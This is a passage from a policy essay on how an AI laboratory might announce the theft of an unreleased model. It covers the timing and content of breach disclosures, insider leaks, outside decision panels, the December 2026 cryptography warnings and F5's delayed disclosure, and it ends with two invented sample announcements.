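There is evidence that companies time breach announcements to limit publicity. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied announcements in the United States between 2008 and 2018. They used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how much business news there was each day, and focused on predictably busy days because companies can't plan around news they don't expect. When the predictable amount of news was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher,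 companies announced 4.44% more breaches.

Companies were more likely to announce on busy news days when breaches were severe, had internal causes, or exposed healthcare data or login details. This timing also appeared to reduce their losses. The median company lost $347 million in market value after announcing on an average news day, compared with $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

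A shift of 4.44% is small, and most companies may not have chosen the day of their announcement. The study covers only breaches that companies announced, so it cannot show how many they concealed. But it suggests that some companies try to avoid attention even when they have already decided to disclose a breach or are legally required to. Companies are probably more tempted to say nothing when no law requires an announcement.

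Suppose announcing the theft costs a company $347 million, and being caught hiding it costs 1.5 times as much, about $520 million. A company that considers only its own losses will stay silent unless the chance of the news leaking is above two-thirds. In the main example, the public would be better off with an announcement whenever that chance is above one-half. If the chance is 60%, the company's silence harms the public, even though the company has calculated its own losses correctly.

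A larger penalty for concealment would encourage disclosure. At a 60% chance of a leak, being found out would have to cost about 1.7 times as much as announcing before concealment stopped saving money. At 20%, it would have to cost five times as much. The $347 million figure comes from breaches of ordinary business and customer data, so an AI laboratory's loss could be quite different, but the ratios would be the same.

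### The most optimistic insider

A large theft investigation might involve dozens of engineers, lawyers and executives, any of whom could tell a journalist. This might offset a company's bias towards silence, but it creates the opposite problem, a bias towards disclosure. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in general terms in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

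Suppose *N* people can each take some action, and one is enough. Each wants to act only if the action would do good. Its true value is *V*, but each person's estimate includes an independent random error. If *F* is the probability distribution of those errors, the chance that at least one person thinks the action worthwhile is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. This problem gets worse as the group grows, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

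In the main example, announcing the theft actually loses 3.6 units when the chance of a leak is 20%. If each insider's estimate is normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 3.6 units, a single insider has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that an announcement would do good. The chance that at least one insider believes this is 58% with five insiders and 97% with 20.

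The curse works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because one person's error can block a good announcement. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and compare it to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Suppose announcing would actually gain 2.4 units, but five executives must all approve it. With the same errors, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them wrongly objects. A laboratory with a cautious approval process and staff who talk too freely could block a good announcement and then suffer an unplanned leak.

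These figures probably exaggerate the number of leaks. Colleagues read the same reports and talk to one another, so a group of 20 may hold only a few independent opinions. The risk of losing their jobs may also deter employees from leaking. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may do some good where other pressures strongly discourage people from acting alone. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them, but many people now think he was right.

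People can also correct for the curse. Someone who thinks an announcement would do a little good can treat everyone else's silence as evidence against making one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that rational people would make this adjustment, and cites experiments in which people behave quite rationally. It still finds that a majority vote would do far better.

The curse also makes *q* larger for a laboratory that has chosen silence. The secret is less likely to last if many employees know about the theft and some strongly disagree with the decision. The laboratory should allow for a leak in its calculation, even if its executives agree to stay silent.

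### Someone outside the laboratory

Giving the decision to an outside body could address both problems. The body would not lose customers by announcing a theft, and an employee who disagreed with the laboratory could take the case there instead of to a journalist. Bostrom and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that people defer to an existing institution where it can prevent unilateral action. They also propose a majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate.

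A panel of five that voted by majority would do much better in the two examples above. It would have about a 3% chance of making the announcement that truly loses 3.6, compared with 58% if any one member could act alone. It would have about an 11% chance of blocking the one that truly gains 2.4, compared with 77% if every member had a veto. This again assumes that the members' errors are independent, so a panel of five people from the same agency would benefit less.

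But an outside body may have its own biases. Swire argues that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no test in the market. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, surveyed 186 American homeland security officials from government and industry. 67% said that the use of labels restricting sensitive but unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five officials said it had decreased. The attacks of September 2001 may have justified some of this increase, but nothing in the survey suggests that officials lean towards openness.

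Shapiro and Siegel also describe a case where the objection to publication was weak. Two researchers had analysed how terrorists could poison the American milk supply and shown their work to officials and the dairy industry months before publication. The Department of Health and Human Services tried to stop the article anyway. Shapiro and Siegel point out that this made sense only if the department knew that the industry had not fixed the weaknesses, in which case publication might have been what the industry needed.

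They argue in their own analysis that a government should often release information when the wider society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They add that sharing it only with people who have a recognised need to know works poorly in practice, as local and federal officials in their survey were still complaining about this more than seven years after 2001. An outside body made up only of security officials might overestimate how well such restricted briefings work, and so underestimate *B*.

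A better panel would include someone who knows how clinics or town utilities respond to warnings. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether everyone an action would affect should vote on it, rather than only those able to take it. The public can't vote on whether to announce a secret theft, because asking them would reveal it, but a few people on the panel could represent their interests.

The panel also needs to hear about the theft. The three American state laws may not require a report until somebody is hurt, and a laboratory has a reason not to report voluntarily if it expects a public announcement to follow. Governments can offer legal protection to companies that report. But Shapiro and Siegel cite a congressional research report that found that protecting infrastructure companies from liability makes them more willing to reveal their weaknesses to the government and less willing to fix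 them. A narrower protection might cover the report itself and leave the company liable for the poor security that allowed the theft.

A firm deadline would limit the company's control over when it discloses a theft. In a Technical University of Munich press release about the study of breach announcements (TUM, 2022), Foerderer says that longer deadlines give companies more opportunity to plan the timing and evade the purpose of disclosure. The same could happen if a laboratory had months to report to the panel, or if the panel could put off its decision indefinitely.

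Even a good national panel could not control what other governments do. If the United States told allies about a theft in confidence, any one of them could announce it, so the government most optimistic about announcing it would decide for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues note that relying on national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between nations. The allies could agree beforehand on who decides, but each would have to accept that its clinics might sometimes not get a warning it would have given them.

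## What an announcement can say, leave out and postpone

A laboratory can decide separately whether, when and to whom it reveals each fact about the theft. This makes it hard to argue that no shorter or later announcement would be better than keeping the theft from the public, as the argument for silence requires.

### Seven facts and who could use them

| Fact | Defenders who need it | Attackers who gain from it |
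|---|---|---|
| A theft occurred | Anyone the thief might attack | Possible buyers who had not heard; the thief, who learns that the laboratory has noticed |
| Which model | Investigators who might recognise its work | Buyers trying to tell a real offer from a fake |
| What it can do | Anyone choosing between precautions | Groups that had not thought of using AI for that purpose |
| Who took it | Governments; that thief's usual targets | Buyers looking for the seller |
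| How the thief got in | Other laboratories and shared suppliers | Anyone planning to rob a laboratory |
| Whether the weakness is fixed | The laboratory's customers and partners | A second thief, if the answer is no |
| What to do now | Clinics, water utilities, software projects, households | Almost nobody |

The laboratory should publish advice to keep an offline backup, because it helps possible victims, such as clinics, and is useless to criminal gangs. The announcement can leave out how the thief stole the model, because clinics don't need to know and the laboratory can phone most of the people who do.

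A clinic doesn't need the model's name either. Naming an unreleased model mostly helps a seller, who can cite the laboratory's confirmation that the model exists. If the model is already famous, leaving out the name protects less, because journalists will guess it.

The public needs to know only enough about the model's abilities to choose precautions. A water utility can prepare if it knows that the model finds and exploits software flaws, but it doesn't need to know that the model beat every rival on a test, which would make the stolen copy more attractive. It is harder to decide whether to mention that the model can help make biological weapons. Leaving this out seems right because a government can warn DNA suppliers privately, although people may trust the laboratory less if they find out later. The laboratory should at least avoid implying that hacking is the only danger.

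The thief's identity rarely changes what a clinic should do, and the laboratory may not know it. Identity matters more if the suspect is a state that usually targets particular people, such as exiled dissidents, who may be too scattered to warn privately.

A laboratory gains little by leaving out whether it has fixed the weakness the thief used, because attackers will assume it hasn't. Suppose 70 of 100 robbed laboratories have fixed the weakness by the time they announce the theft, and 63 of those say so. The other 7 don't mention a fix, and neither do the 30 that haven't finished. An attacker who reads an announcement with no mention of a fix can then infer an 81% chance (30 in 37) that the weakness is still there. The laboratory does better to fix the weakness first and then say that it has.

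### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies had to warn people about a danger they did not want to describe. Websites, banks and Bitcoin wallets rely for their security on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. The two main families of methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics and should also resist a future quantum computer.

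On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It called them part of "a significant threat" and told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum methods faster. That same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

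Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. They had promptly reported the discoveries to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that there was no immediate threat and that the remedy was the post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. They did not name an algorithm or disclose the methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies also tightened security around their most capable models, which makes sense because a thief who took one might be able to repeat the discovery.

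The vagueness seems to have protected the methods, which are probably the most valuable part to an attacker, but it did much less to hide which algorithms were weak. The NSA had told operators to check for a list of algorithms that included the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or two larger curves. Within hours, Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

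That inference could be wrong. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified one of the larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. But people with inside information soon began to disclose some of what they knew. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

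None of this is official, but an attacker with a strong AI model now has a good idea of where to look. Part of the leak was hard to avoid, because engineers have to know what to replace, and telling them comes close to listing the weaknesses. A laboratory announcing a theft has less of this problem, because it can tell a clinic to make backups without revealing anything about the model or the break-in.

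### What people guessed

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing on something serious. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." He then softened his advice, telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). If the Financial Times' sources are right, anyone who took his first advice literally might have spent scarce time replacing RSA before the weaker curves.

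Others went further. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspected that the agency had kept the weakness secret for years so that it could spy. In *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) took the notice, on the day it appeared, as strong evidence that AI had found an efficient solution, at least in theory, to one of the underlying mathematical problems.

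In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that people will panic and rush to replace encryption, which would cost more than a planned replacement and could knock important systems offline. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so they cannot correct bad guesses. This is a drawback of a partial announcement, though Hurst and Valsorda largely agreed on what to do despite disagreeing about what had happened.

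Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on 3 December that Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low. After the companies' statement two days later, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, so investors may have been reacting sensibly to true news, and vagueness may not explain the fall. Naming the curves might have pushed the price lower still.

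Some owners may also have protected themselves. Tsai cites a CoinDesk report that four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses hours after the government's warning. The timing could be a coincidence.

British officials revealed no more about the algorithms but gave the public clearer answers. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, a report for The Record, Martin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. Devices that update automatically would receive the protection. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This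 Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, similarly tell ordinary users only to keep their software up to date.

Much of the confusion seems to have come from official notices that disagreed about the severity. The government could have made them consistent without revealing anything more. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid another chaotic round of warnings. A laboratory and a government announcing a theft should agree beforehand on how serious it is and use the same words.

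Silence would not have prevented speculation either. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes rumours that circulated before the NSA said anything, some apparently based on a misreading of remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, examines an earlier scare over a separate Anthropic result about the post-quantum standards. A group of respected cryptographers had set up a website promising a statement, and people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. The group found no practical break. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice when the answer is only days away, but a laboratory should not announce in advance that an important statement is coming.

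In the cryptography case, nobody has shown that an attacker already has the companies' findings, whereas a thief has the stolen model from the first day. This difference matters a great deal for the timing of an announcement.

### Waiting for a repair or a countermeasure

The laboratory can reasonably delay the announcement for a repair that takes days. If the full repair will take six months, the laboratory shouldn't wait for it, because it can often disconnect the system the thief came through much sooner, and that may be enough to keep a second thief from using the same route.

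A laboratory can usually give general advice now and release countermeasures later, instead of waiting to announce the theft until the countermeasures are ready. Suppose the thief attacks 20 clinics a week. General advice would prevent 2 of these attacks a week, and adding new patches and detection rules, ready in four weeks, would raise that to 8.

| Over 12 weeks | First 4 weeks | Last 8 weeks | Attacks prevented |
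|---|---|---|---|
| Announce now, add countermeasures later | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 72 |
| Wait for countermeasures | 0 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 |

Waiting leads to eight more attacks in this example. It could still be the better choice if announcing early caused more than eight additional attacks, or if the first warning left people so tired of warnings that the later protection shrank by more than an eighth.

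Software developers have a stronger reason to wait than victims of theft do. PHP's developers planned to publish flaws and their fixes together because a description of a flaw can help attackers exploit it. A careful announcement of a theft contains no such description. FireEye released its countermeasures with its announcement, but it took only about two weeks to do so and knew exactly which tools it had lost.

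### F5 and the Attorney General's delay

Under Item 1.05 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K, a listed company generally has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, but can leave out technical details that would impede its response. American securities law also has a formal procedure for delaying disclosure.

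The US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure by notifying the Commission in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only on national security grounds. Any longer delay needs the Commission's approval.

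F5, whose equipment manages traffic for many large networks, used this procedure in 2025. According to its 8-K filing, F5 learned on 9 August that a nation-state attacker had gained access to its systems. The attacker had kept that access for a long time and downloaded files, including some of F5's source code for its BIG-IP products and information about flaws it had not yet disclosed. The Justice Department decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. F5 announced the theft on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it, and released patches the same day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA immediately ordered federal civilian agencies to install them.

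The delay gave F5 time to prepare patches before other attackers learned that somebody had a list of its unfixed flaws, but its customers didn't know during those weeks that a hostile state had the list. F5 said it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws, which suggests the delay did little harm, though a skilled state attacker might have gone unnoticed.

A laboratory would gain less from a similar delay, because no patch can disable the stolen model. The laboratory could use the time to run its own copy on important software and report the flaws, but it could also do this after an announcement. If general advice would prevent two attacks a week, a 67-day silence would allow about 19 preventable attacks. The silence would do no harm if the thief never used the model, but the laboratory usually can't tell whether the thief has used it.

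The securities rule is also designed for investors. It doesn't apply to a laboratory that has no reporting duties to the Commission, and a theft could endanger clinics without affecting the share price much.

### A deadline

A laboratory that plans to announce "when it is safe" may never do so. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, handles a similar problem with a deadline. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

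Ninety days would be far too long to wait if the thief is already attacking people. A laboratory could set a limit of perhaps two weeks, and announce earlier if the news starts to leak or it finds evidence of an attack. It should write the announcement on the first day so that, if a journalist calls about the theft, clinics can get official advice together with the news. This would lower the value for the extra harm caused by a leak in the earlier formula.

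### Different details for different audiences

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how to estimate the harm that advanced AI could do. They argue that progress will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure", independent evaluation, and institutions that keep the estimates up to date. Their subject is risk models rather than thefts, but deciding what to disclose is difficult in both cases. Publishing an estimate that traces each step from an AI ability to a successful attack could help an attacker plan, but withholding it prevents outsiders from checking it.

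Under tiered disclosure of a theft, a government would hear everything, other laboratories would hear how the thief got in, software makers would hear about the flaws the model finds in their products, and the public would hear that a theft occurred and what to do.

Information shared in tiers can leak. In December's cryptography case, people with private information were talking to journalists and experts within about a day of the first public notice. Once the public knows there is a secret, anyone who knows part of it will get calls. The most dangerous facts should therefore go to the fewest people. With the 0.1% chance of a leak per organisation used earlier, telling 20 laboratories and suppliers how the thief got in carries a 2% risk of a leak, and telling 200 carries an 18% risk. That rate was invented, and the risk would presumably be higher after a public announcement. Telling each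 group only what it needs also helps. A DNA supplier that knows only that it should check orders more strictly for six months cannot leak the model's name.

Partial statements also let people guess by elimination what was left out. Suppose a laboratory has five models and refuses to say which one the thief took. If it then denies that three of them were involved, only two remain. To prevent this, the laboratory has to decide beforehand which questions it won't answer, and refuse to answer them even when the truth would be reassuring.

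A vague announcement is most harmful when it leaves defenders guessing as well as attackers. Valsorda and a capable attacker could both work out from the NSA's list what to replace first, but a clinic's part-time technician probably could not. Small defenders can therefore end up knowing less than the people who want to attack them. The laboratory can avoid this by giving specific advice while keeping its description of the model vague.

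### Two sample announcements

Both of these invented announcements concern the hypothetical theft. The first is careless.

> We are devastated to report that a highly sophisticated attacker has stolen Orion-9, our unreleased model and the most powerful AI ever built. Orion-9 can break into almost any computer and can teach a complete beginner to make a deadly virus. The attacker got in through our contractors' remote-access software, which we are working to secure. We fear that Orion-9 is already for sale on criminal forums. We take security extremely seriously and urge everyone to remain vigilant.

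The second comes a week after the laboratory discovered the theft.

> In early March someone copied one of our AI models without permission. We discovered this on 23 March. We do not know who has the copy or whether they have used it. The model could help them find and exploit weaknesses in software, among other things. We have closed the route they used, and an outside company has checked our work. The government and other AI developers have the technical details. Please install security updates within days, keep a backup that is disconnected from your network, and require a second proof of identity at login. Our website has free instructions for small organisations. If you have had an unusual attack since early March, please keep the records and contact us. We will publish an update on 30 April, even if we have nothing new to report.

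A careful announcement describes the model only well enough to explain the advice. Naming the model and calling it the most powerful ever built makes the stolen copy sound more desirable and gives swindlers a name to use for their fakes.

The claim about a beginner and a deadly virus is an exaggeration that might inspire somebody, much as Cohen's bag of sugar may have impressed al-Zawahiri, and hardly any reader could use it to protect themselves. The careful version uses the phrase "among other things", which is truthful without pointing to biology. A reporter will probably ask what the other things are, so the laboratory needs to agree with the government beforehand on how to decline to answer.

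A second thief could also learn from the careless version which software to attack and that it is still vulnerable. In the careful version, the laboratory fixes the software before announcing the theft, and the outside check gives readers some reason to believe that the fix was made. The laboratory shares the technical details with people who can use them to protect other laboratories.

The laboratory has no evidence that the model is for sale. The careless version of the announcement includes a guess that it is, and where, which buyers could use to start looking. "We do not know" is more accurate, and a clinic can take the same precautions either way.

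Telling a clinic to "remain vigilant" doesn't tell it what to do. The careful version lists three precautions, tells small organisations where to find help, and gives victims a reason to keep evidence they might otherwise delete. Knowing the date of the theft helps victims decide which attacks to look at again. The date also shows the thief how long the laboratory took to notice, but that seems a minor drawback.

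Finally, the careful version promises an update on a fixed date. This gives journalists less reason to treat each week without news as a sign of something worse, and makes it harder for the laboratory to stop discussing the theft.

Even a carefully worded announcement tells a gang that somebody outside the laboratory has a model that is good at hacking. No wording can remove that hazard, but the gang would still have to find the thief, and the announcement would not give the thief's name, suggest where to look or confirm the model's name.
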